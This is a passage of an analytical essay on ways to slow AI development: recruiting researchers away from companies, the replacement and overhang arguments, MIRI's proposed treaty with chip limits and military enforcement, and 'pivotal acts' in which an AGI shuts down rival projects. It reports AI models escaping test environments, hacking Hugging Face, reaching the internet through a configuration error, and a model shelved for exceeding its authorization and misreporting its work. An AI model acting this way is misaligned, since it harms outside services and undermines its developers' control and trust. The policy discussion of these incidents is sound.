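A law or an agreed moratorium does better because it takes the decision away from the most extreme person on each side. The difficult case is a developer that would ignore it. Bostrom and his co-authors consider five countries that could each alter the climate, one of which will go ahead whatever the others decide. They suggest that the other four might fairly exclude it from their vote. By the same reasoning, a developer that rejects any collective decision has a weaker claim to take part in one. But the four countries would still have to agree on a response, whereas a lone saboteur excludes everyone else from the decision as well as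 the developer.

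## Stopping one developer, and who takes its place

A developer can be stopped without force if its researchers resign, the public turns against it or its managers decide to halt. Such plans are mostly lawful, and far fewer people have to agree to them than to a treaty. But they stop only part of the world's work on advanced AI, so the delay depends on what the other developers do next.

### Appeals and payments to researchers

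In 2022 a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong compared the effort to prevent an AI catastrophe with Israel's policy towards Iran's nuclear programme. Israel has missile defences, but it also seeks sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade Iranian scientists to defect, because every day without an Iranian bomb is a gain. The writer was surprised that people who expected AI to kill everyone worked almost entirely on alignment and hardly tried to talk researchers at the leading companies out of building it. The writer proposed only nonviolent outreach.

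The writer had tried this once with EleutherAI, a nonprofit group that released large language models openly. After about an hour of polite argument on the group's chat server, some members agreed that publishing one technique had been a mistake, and admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing exciting work. Soon afterwards the group began trying to use its models for alignment research, but it had already hinted at this in public, and the writer did not know whether the conversation had made any difference. EleutherAI's members were also easier to persuade because many of them already worried about AGI. A reader warned that most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share this worry.

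Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, described how accusing an AI researcher of hastening the apocalypse can backfire. The researcher tells the accuser to go away, and when a more careful person turns up later, the researcher has "already heard the argument" and thinks it stupid. Byrnes advised treating researchers as future allies. His warning matters most for small groups of hard-to-replace people, because everyone who wants to persuade them has to approach the same few.

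Persuasion also tends to work on the people a cautious outsider would most want to stay. If the most worried researchers leave, those who worry least will build AGI. The writer replied that a worried researcher who still speeds up AGI offers little protection, and that someone who is persuaded but stays may steer the company towards alignment work. Approaching people who already build AI at least avoids habryka's worry that publicity draws more people into building it.

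*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists payments among the ways to stop people from advancing AI when they do not agree that it is dangerous. One reader of the 2022 post put the lowest salary of a DeepMind researcher at $400,000, and at that rate it would cost $40 million a year to match the pay of 100 researchers. If the company had, for illustration, 1,000 equally able researchers, losing 100 without replacing them would put it about five weeks behind over a year. Replacing them with people 90% as good would reduce the delay to less than four days. A standing offer of money for leaving would also give people a reason to join. Payments make more sense for a few exceptional researchers, and one commenter on Grace's essay suggested hiring such people away to work on something less dangerous.

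### Campaigns against one company

Grace thought that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly. They had spent about fifteen years on the ambitious project of designing a safe superintelligence, yet they thought persuading people not to build a dangerous one was hopelessly ambitious. She suspected that the phrase "slowing down AI" made them think of terrorism or an impossible world agreement, when most of the options are ordinary, such as talking to funders, publishing less, or agreeing in advance when to pause a line of research. They also seemed to think a delay was worthless unless it could last forever. Grace argued that the first guess about slowing AI down should be "probably" instead of "of course not", though she did not claim that any particular plan would work.

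Some of the objections she answers apply especially to campaigns against a single company. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that criticism mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, which leads back to the objection Larsen considers strongest. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued similarly that if public pressure leads to limits on "AGI companies", these may bind the companies that have safety teams but not those that deny building AGI. Byrnes feared that a push for regulation would fail and also make AI researchers see alignment people as enemies and Luddites.

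Grace replies that caution is not a betrayal of AI researchers, many of whom share the worry. The median researcher in a survey she cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. The companies might retaliate, but she considers that a downside to weigh, not evidence that the campaigners have done wrong. If alignment researchers cannot risk offending the companies, someone else can run the campaign.

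These are good answers to the worry about damaged relations, but they do not answer Alexander and Shah's objection, because the careful company falls behind no matter who campaigns against it. Campaigners could target the least careful company instead, but that company probably also cares least about their opinion.

### How replacement works

Suppose that company A would build a dangerous system on date *T₁*, and that company B, the next in line, would do so on date *T₂*. If A stops and nothing else changes, B builds the system on *T₂*, so

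**delay = T₂ − T₁**

Stopping a company gains time only if that company would have been first, and the time gained is its lead over the next company. If five companies are equally likely to be first, and the winner would be seven weeks ahead of the next, then stopping one at random gains an average of 1.4 weeks, or about ten days.

Stopping A may also change *T₂*. If B relies on A's published methods, B will take longer without them. A company that publishes its results therefore helps its rivals more than an equally skilled one that keeps them secret, and persuading it to publish less may gain some time even if it keeps working. But if A's staff, customers and investors move to B, *T₂* comes sooner. If A leads by seven weeks and its former staff speed B up by three, stopping A gains only four weeks.

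Critics of the comparison with Iran stressed that other developers could replace one that was stopped. One critic argued that Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, whereas AI companies can retrain people from neighbouring fields, and other companies would hire anyone who lost a job at DeepMind or OpenAI. The writer answered that very few organisations were really advancing the field in 2022, but conceded that delaying tactics would probably stop working once everyone knew that AGI could be built for between $1 billion and $10 billion, because by then the leading companies would have no secrets left to publish.

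### How long the lead is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into an index of AI models' capabilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, but the median leading model led for only about seven weeks. The second-longest lead lasted just over three months. The leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, so the few organisations that were indispensable in 2022 now have close competitors.

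Other measurements by Epoch AI show how much longer the delay could be if a whole group of developers stopped. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A separate Epoch AI comparison covers American and Chinese models since 2023.

| Who stops | Who takes over | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The maker of the leading model | The next developer | About 7 weeks (median) |
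| All makers of closed models | Makers of open-weight models | About 4 months |
| All American developers | Chinese developers | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Yudkowsky's guess in April 2022 was of the same order: if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world "a year(?) later". In *AGI Ruin* he expected five other developers to be capable of destroying the world within two years of the first. In the earlier lottery model, a seven-week delay adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a solution, and a seven-month delay adds about 1.2.

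The seven-week figure is only a rough bound. A model's stay at the top can end because its own maker releases a better one, in which case the company's lead is longer than the model's. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a much stronger one it has not released. A developer could also have a small lead in general ability and a large one in the skill that turns out to be dangerous, such as doing AI research without human help. The followers in the table could study the leaders' products throughout the period Epoch measured. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have less to copy and might take longer to catch up than these gaps suggest.

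### The overhang objection

Critics of pausing also argue that developers would quickly make up the lost time. During a halt in training, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding more efficient methods. These unused chips and methods are called an overhang. When training resumes, developers can use them all at once, and capabilities jump. Shah gave this as a reason against slowing AI down, since the jump could make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a general pause would backfire, partly for the same reason.

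How serious this is depends on how fast the resources pile up. Suppose that AI normally advances by one step a year, and that during a pause of *P* years chips and ideas accumulate at a fraction *k* of the usual rate. When the pause ends, capabilities jump by *k* × *P* steps, and for any system beyond that jump

**lasting delay = (1 − k) × P**

If *k* is one half, a two-year pause delays later systems by one year. If *k* is 1, it doesn't delay them at all, and developers also skip two generations of weaker systems that they could have studied first. But if the very next step is the dangerous one, a two-year pause postpones it by a year even when *k* is 1, because nobody builds it until the pause is over. The first system anyone builds after the pause, however, will be a step beyond it.

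One reply is that *k* is probably well below 1, although nobody has measured it for a real pause. Sales of new models help to pay for chips, and by training large models researchers learn a good deal that they could not learn otherwise. Limits on chip production would lower *k* further. Grace thought it plausible that fast progress now is safer for reasons like these, but equally plausible that it is not, and she knew of no decisive analysis.

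The objection is much weaker against one company halting alone. Its rivals keep training, so unused chips and ideas do not build up across the industry. The company can later resume training with newer chips and whatever methods its rivals have published. It may lose less by pausing than its managers fear, but the rest of the world gains little time because the rivals never stopped.

### The pauses of 2026

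The events of 2026 provide a partial test. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, distinguishes two kinds of slowdown in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A developer is "burning a lead" if it slows down by no more than its advantage over the next developer, and "dropping out of the race" if it slows down even though it will fall behind. Anthropic now promises only to burn a lead. A typical model leads for seven weeks, so the conditions for such a pause may seldom arise, and any pause would be short.

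In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research clusters, and later wrote that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to research. For two weeks, it also stopped some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

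OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, after only 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some escaped through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws and cut off internet access before it restarted training. In a separate review, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

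In late September OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a report that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI itself said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The gap was about seven weeks, as long as a typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index.

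OpenAI's main rivals kept releasing models during those seven weeks. Google made Gemini 4 Argon widely available in mid-October, and two weeks later Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its successor in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* quotes him as saying the new model shows the pace at which Google is "pushing the frontier forward". The model scored 59 on an index of nine tests, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. At first, only selected security experts could use it. On November 9 Anthropic followed with two more models, which it described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

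This is what we would expect if rivals take the place of a developer that stops, but the evidence is limited. Companies plan and train models months before they release them, so a rival that became more cautious in September might not show it by November. OpenAI also stopped to secure its own systems rather than to buy time for the whole field, and it started again when it judged those systems secure. A long halt in which the developer openly asked others to join might have a different effect.

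### Reasons to stop alone

Even if one developer's halt gains only a few weeks, it may persuade other developers to stop. Grace's simple race model shows when this could work. Each of two players decides whether to spend 1 unit building an AI. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other, but if anyone builds, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 instead. With *p* at 50%, the best move is to copy the other player. If the other builds, building loses 6 units on average and holding back loses 10. If the other holds back, building loses 1 unit on average and holding back loses nothing. The same payoffs imply that a player should always build if *p* is below 45%, and never if it is above 90%. One developer's halt can therefore change a rival's decision only if *p* is between those values, and only if the rival agrees that the risk is that high.

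Carlsmith gives illustrative figures that can be used to estimate how persuasive the example set by dropping out has to be. The risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its less careful competitor does, and 10% if both go slowly. If each is equally likely to win the race, racing carries a 55% risk. Dropping out raises the risk to 60% if the competitor carries on and lowers it to 10% if the competitor stops too, so it reduces the overall risk only if there is more than a 10% chance that the competitor will stop. That might be achievable with one competitor. If four competitors would all have to stop, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the chance that they all stop is about 6%, which is below the 10% needed.

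A halt can also provide evidence of danger, because outsiders have good reason to take a warning seriously when a company gives up revenue or research time over it. OpenAI's pauses came with useful disclosures, including how its agents had escaped, and it told more than 100 organisations about their unauthorised activity. It could have published all this without pausing, but pausing gave it time to look for more flaws. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, did not expect the danger to stay within one company, and in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) he speaks of an urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere.

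A developer that drops out can still do safety research and give it to those who remain. In one version of Grace's more detailed model, a careful developer faces a rival that spends everything on capabilities, and the rival gets half the benefit of the careful developer's safety work. The careful developer's best strategy is to work only on safety, even though it will then certainly lose the race, because making the rival safer matters more than having a chance to win. Grace calls these models flawed, and the result depends on the rival using the research. Carlsmith also thinks that sharing safety research offsets only part of the danger from the developers that stay in the race.

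The remaining reason, avoiding complicity, does not depend on anyone else's response. Carlsmith notes that a developer may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else is going to do it anyway. A person who does something terrible is not excused because others were willing to do it. This is a reason to refuse to take part, but it does not show that refusing gains any time. A single researcher who resigns from the imaginary company with 1,000 staff, and whose successor is 90% as good, sets it back by less than an hour a year, but may still be right to resign.

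## Seeking a worldwide halt at long odds

Stopping one developer gains little time because the others continue. A halt covering every country could last for decades because no developer would be left to continue the work. Governments would have to agree to the halt and enforce it, and for years MIRI thought they never would.

### How MIRI came to campaign for a ban

MIRI was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It started a large new research programme in 2017 and admitted in late 2020 that the programme had largely failed.

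Politics looked no better to Yudkowsky in 2021. He said the world would never coordinate well enough to shut down progress in computing, so the problem humanity faced was technical. He suggested that people who hoped to solve it through policy should first win a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought such a ban would be far easier to achieve than stopping AGI.

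In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main goal was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan that it knew of looked even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to impose a halt later.

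One staff member disagreed with the change, expecting more from technical evidence that could persuade companies and government advisers than from a push for major regulation within three years.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Members of Congress had been asking what legislation would help, and MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offered one answer. MIRI presented it as an illustration by people who were not policymakers or experts in international law. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium based partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

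### Limits on chips, training and research

In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which proposes that the United States and China begin the halt and then bring in other countries. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

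The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives these thresholds:

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Any | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Any | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

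These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally train another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could still use existing models.

Governments would enforce the limits mainly by controlling chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run between the two main thresholds. Either country could also request inspections at short notice and gather information from its own spies and from whistleblowers.

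Limiting chips is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal maximum would produce a model as capable as one that needs 27 times as much computing today. To keep the same degree of control, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored hardware from 16 H100 chips to about a fifth of one within four years. The rules would then cover many home computers, since an H100 has only three to ten times the capacity of most of them.

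The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade monitoring. Its backers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, few enough for governments to interview them and watch for violations. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal.

### How long it would last

MIRI wants the halt to continue until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Before lifting it, governments might require alignment researchers to have solved problems reliably for years and to agree that their methods work. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years.

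Such a long halt avoids the main weakness of short delays. In the earlier sequential model, three extra years achieve nothing, but twenty are enough. In the lottery model, twenty extra years raise the chance of success by about 27 percentage points.

Researchers could also keep using existing AI systems as assistants during the halt. But they could not freely test new alignment methods on the largest models, because the limits cover further training as well. The international body that runs the agreement could approve some training for safety work, and the halt's value would depend partly on how readily it did so.

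### Enforcement by states

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was better than nothing but declined to sign, because he knew of no plan that six more months would make succeed. His *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) instead called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement assembled the chips for such a run, he wrote, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

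Yudkowsky wanted states to be willing to strike even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. Many people took this as a call for nuclear strikes. He explained that he meant conventional strikes and that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He was asking states to accept the risk that the other side would break that taboo.

MIRI's later draft has the same last resort but puts more steps before it. Under it, states with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. They could attack the facility only in an emergency or after other methods had failed. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage and end the attack once the work had stopped. A council of the leading members, at first just the United States and China,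 would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If that review came only afterwards, the unilateralist's curse would still apply, because one overconfident government could act alone.

Some critics saw no real difference between Yudkowsky's proposal and a call for private violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he replies that people can predict and avoid the force behind a good law because they know which few authorities may use it and what they must do to be left alone. A private attacker, he says, follows no rule that others can learn. He also argues that private violence could not achieve a halt, because a ban works only if it applies everywhere, and others would continue the work of any person or company that an attacker stopped.

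The point about replacement is more useful here because it does not depend on trusting governments. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence but denied that states always punish predictably. The reader cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament used force against Charles I in the name of rules that the king was breaking.

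Yudkowsky's distinction is also weaker for a country that never joined the agreement. Its government could still avoid an attack by obeying, but only by obeying a rule it had not accepted. Yudkowsky admits that this would be extraordinary, and cites Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* supported that attack but replied that it was unlawful and that no treaty had authorised it, and knew of no treaty that permits force against an outsider who has not attacked first. MIRI points instead to Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can authorise force. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto this, including Russia, Yudkowsky's example of a country that might refuse to join.

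### What failure would cost

A campaign for a halt can fail because governments never adopt the treaty, or because they adopt it and it later collapses, perhaps violently. The first is far more likely if the treaty's backers are right about the odds.

If governments never adopt a halt, the campaign will have used up money, attention and perhaps credibility. MIRI spent about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025. The larger loss may be the alignment research that campaigners would otherwise have done. If the field has a 2% chance of solving alignment each year, and that chance is proportional to effort, then moving 5% of the field's effort to campaigning lowers the chance by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The table compares this loss with the expected gain from a twenty-year halt, using the figure of 27 points and assuming that developers use any solution.

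| Chance that the campaign wins the halt | Largest loss on failure before it does net harm | How long 5% of the field could campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | The whole ten years before AGI |
| 1% | 0.27 points | Nearly 3 years |
| 0.1% | 0.027 points | About 3 months |

At a 1% chance of success, the campaign justifies a much higher risk of failure than most long shots do, because a halt would be so valuable and a failed campaign would leave other plans mostly intact. But it does not justify unlimited effort, and at 0.1% the research lost to even this modest diversion soon outweighs the expected benefit. The estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, since many good campaigners are not alignment researchers and would have no research to give up.

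A failed campaign may also produce something useful. Tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and developing ways to verify training make up most of what MIRI's off switch requires, and they would also help with many weaker policies. Failure could therefore result in almost no loss, or even a gain.

The risk that a treaty collapses after adoption is harder to dismiss. Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of lasting and a 40% chance of ending in a disaster that lowers the chance of survival. If someone puts the chance of survival without a treaty at only 10%, the disaster can lower it by at most 10 percentage points. A treaty that would add 27 points if it lasted therefore raises the chance by at least 12 points on average. For someone who starts at 90%, a lasting treaty can add at most 10 points, so the treaty does net harm if the disaster would lower the chance by more than 15.

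This explains much of the argument over the *Time* essay. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the proposal made sense for someone who considers doom more than 99% likely, but was "absolutely insane" given the commenter's own estimate of below 20%. The commenter supported treaties but objected to bombing data centres in China and, on reflection, probably in less powerful countries too. Even if humanity survived a nuclear war, the war would kill enormous numbers of people, and that harm has to be counted separately from the chance of survival.

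### Weak rules, cheating and concentrated power

The campaign could also partly succeed and produce a bad law, such as a national ban that may only move the work abroad. When supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky what he thought, he said a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. Weak proposals can therefore be improved if someone notices the flaw. An international treaty that nobody enforced would be worse, because the most careful developers would obey it and the others would gain ground.

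Secret projects threaten even a strong treaty. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that governments probably did not have large secret facilities yet, but might build them once they understood what superintelligence would mean for their power. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that compliance is hard to verify, especially when it requires telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

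The draft also leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using AI. A government that openly broke the agreement might therefore build a dangerous system before others could stop it. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories would give others a decade or more to respond, but they judge this too costly. They admit that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a rival's secret project and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the halt ended this way, the race that followed could be more desperate than the one before it.

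Another objection is that a worldwide ban would need a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that people said the same about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, yet governments greatly slowed their spread without a tyranny. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, since the nuclear treaties did not try to stop research that might eventually run on ordinary computers. MIRI's draft agreement would also give the United States and China control, and keep the results of some tests secret by default.

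Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers but consider the present course more dangerous. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to people who expect alignment to succeed. It is a weaker reply to people who share MIRI's view, because they expect an uncontrolled system to kill everyone, including its owners. For them, the risk of extinction has to justify accepting more government power.

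### Credibility and attention

Blunt demands for a halt might make the subject look absurd or turn it into a partisan fight. In the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one person reported that the reaction inside a leading AI company was mostly that Yudkowsky seemed "an unhinged lunatic". Others feared that the piece would make the jobs of colleagues working on alignment harder. But some supporters thought he was simply telling people the truth after years of more calculated messages had failed.

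Reactions outside the field were milder. A reader sent the essay to four friends who did not work on AI. At least two wanted safeguards or a drastic slowdown, although one found the writing overwrought. A Fox News reporter also asked about the danger at a White House press briefing. These reactions don't show whether the essay affected policy, but they are some evidence against the prediction that an extreme demand would only drive people away. However, if campaigners say that disaster is close and several uneventful years follow, people may ignore the next warning.

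One critic of MIRI's change of direction predicted that the institute would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical research. An all-or-nothing campaign can also take attention from smaller reforms with better odds. MIRI's answer is to work up to the treaty in stages, so that the first steps are useful even if the treaty never comes.

### The odds as they looked in 2026

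In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. MIRI nevertheless saw some progress. Members of Congress had told it that the book influenced their thinking, and its talks with policymakers were more productive than a year earlier.

In May 2026 MIRI described what it called a plausible path to adoption, but gave no probability. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come after they had tested ways to verify them. MIRI does not expect governments to go straight to a full treaty, but notes that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't". It thinks an alarming near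 miss, among other events, could change their minds.

Two months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic that summer show that companies will make real sacrifices once they are alarmed. The pauses are weaker evidence that governments would do the same, because governments would have to trust a rival for decades.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal when he wrote the *Time* essay, and he has since said that he turned to policy because there was nothing else left. But a person who decided in April 2022 that no lawful plan was worth trying would have seen the subject raised at a White House press briefing less than a year later. Anyone who had acted violently on that belief could have damaged the campaign before it began.

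Even a slightly lower chance of a halt would matter. The lone act considered earlier, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining three years, adds about 0.005 percentage points to the chance of a solution. A 1% chance of a twenty-year halt adds 0.27 points. If the act lowered the chance of the halt from 1% to 0.98%, for instance by making supporters of a halt look dangerous, it would cancel its own expected gain.

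## Using an advanced AI to shut down rival projects

A treaty to halt AI development needs governments that trust each other. Before MIRI began campaigning for such a treaty, Yudkowsky argued that humanity could survive only if one of the first groups to build AGI used it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. He and his colleagues call this a pivotal act. It is an extreme unilateral plan, since one developer would impose a halt on every other company and government.

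### What counts as pivotal

*Pivotal act*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, limits the term to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, researchers use it for a good event that settles the outcome or drastically improves the odds. The definition is deliberately narrow because people are tempted to stretch it. For example, someone with a grant to prevent human extinction might prefer to write an easier paper about unemployed truck drivers, and justify it by arguing that unemployment makes countries more hostile, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent.

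The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1% isn't pivotal, and neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although the latter would be highly desirable.

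Most short delays fail this test. In June 2022, Raemon complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter replied that such a delay can qualify if somebody has a way to use the time to bring about a good outcome. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives those six years. Otherwise, the act has to delay AGI for as long as alignment takes, which the commenter thought Yudkowsky's own examples would do.

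### Why one safe AI would not be enough

Suppose a careful company builds an AGI that harms nobody. Chips and methods continue to spread, and eventually a less careful company builds one that kills everyone. In a September 2021 debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about alignment, Yudkowsky thought that in the best case only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years. Somebody would have to use that period to prevent the disaster. A weak and harmless AI would not help. *AGI Ruin* points out that a sponge is also very safe, but building one does not stop the next company from building a dangerous AGI.

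Yudkowsky's usual example of a sufficient act is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train AI. He offers it as a slight overestimate of the power needed. Tiny machines would have to find every chip in a complicated world, and he thinks aligning an AI to do this would be needlessly difficult. If anyone is outraged, he can truthfully answer that he doesn't plan to do it. But he told Ngo that the act he really had in mind was also politically unacceptable, so his denial doesn't rule out something equally drastic.

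Yudkowsky also argues that no safe AI could be strong enough to shut down rival projects. If an act were easy enough for a harmless system, people could probably carry it out now, and nobody has found such an act. This is a good reason for doubt but not a proof, since some tasks may need an enormous amount of ordinary work rather than dangerous abilities. Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require still more dangerous abilities, such as writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments wrote such code without causing a disaster, so Ngo's suggestion works at least for failures that a test can score.

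Another candidate is to have an AI copy fifty human researchers into computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. If alignment needs thirty years of sequential work, the copies could finish it in about 26 hours. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, liked a version in which the copies would also monitor AI projects around the world and intervene narrowly, without destroying property on a large scale. The copying would still require an AI powerful enough to be dangerous.

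### The steps of the plan

The plan uses a limited AI to enforce a delay, and the delay to solve alignment properly. Each step has its own conditions.

| Step | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| A careful group builds AGI | It is among the first, and any others with AGI hold back |
| The group aligns the AGI for one large task | The method works on a dangerous system at the first attempt |
| The AGI stops all rival projects | It finishes before a rival catches up, overlooks nobody and causes no disaster of its own |
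| The halt lasts | Nobody rebuilds in secret, and no state responds with a war |
| Researchers solve alignment in full | The group waits until they have finished, and then uses the result well |

If each step has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has a 17% chance. At 50% a step, it has a 3% chance.

If the group fails at the first step, it may lose little more than its work, but it may not notice a failure at the second until the third, when it gives a dangerous system permission to act on the whole world. *AGI Ruin* compares such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable. The group also can't practise destroying the world's chips, because people would notice the first failed attempt.

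At that point the loss on failure, *h*, may be everybody's entire remaining chance of survival. The act then raises the survival chance only if

**r > s**

where *r* is the chance that humanity survives if the group acts, and *s* is the chance if it does not. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that could do the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If that means *r* is about 50%, someone who puts *s* at 5% sees a gain of 45 percentage points. Someone who puts *s* at 80% sees a loss of 30 points, in addition to the harm to people who survive.

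The group itself would estimate both numbers, probably in secret and after years of work towards this step. If several groups could act, the unilateralist's curse implies that the one with the most misplaced trust in its own system would probably act first.

More recent evidence makes the third step look harder. The leading model typically has a lead of about seven weeks, which is shorter than the three months at the bottom of Yudkowsky's range. A company's private lead in AGI could be longer, but the company would have to align the system and complete the act in that time. The attack on Hugging Face also showed that an AI can go beyond what its developers have authorised. In a pivotal act, developers would give an AI permission to interfere with other people's computers and rely on it to go no further than they authorised.

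### Pressure inside the group

Even a complete shutdown of rival projects might buy little time. In a 2024 LessWrong post tagged *Pivotal acts*, Thomas Cederborg argues that people inside the group could have strong reasons to hurry. He imagines a project that makes its members more intelligent, one generation at a time. They build a limited AI that removes every outside threat and gives them unlimited time to design a more powerful one. The newest generation then discovers that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they will take away its vote. It therefore has a reason to push for launching the more powerful AI early, while it still has influence, and its members may be unusually persuasive.

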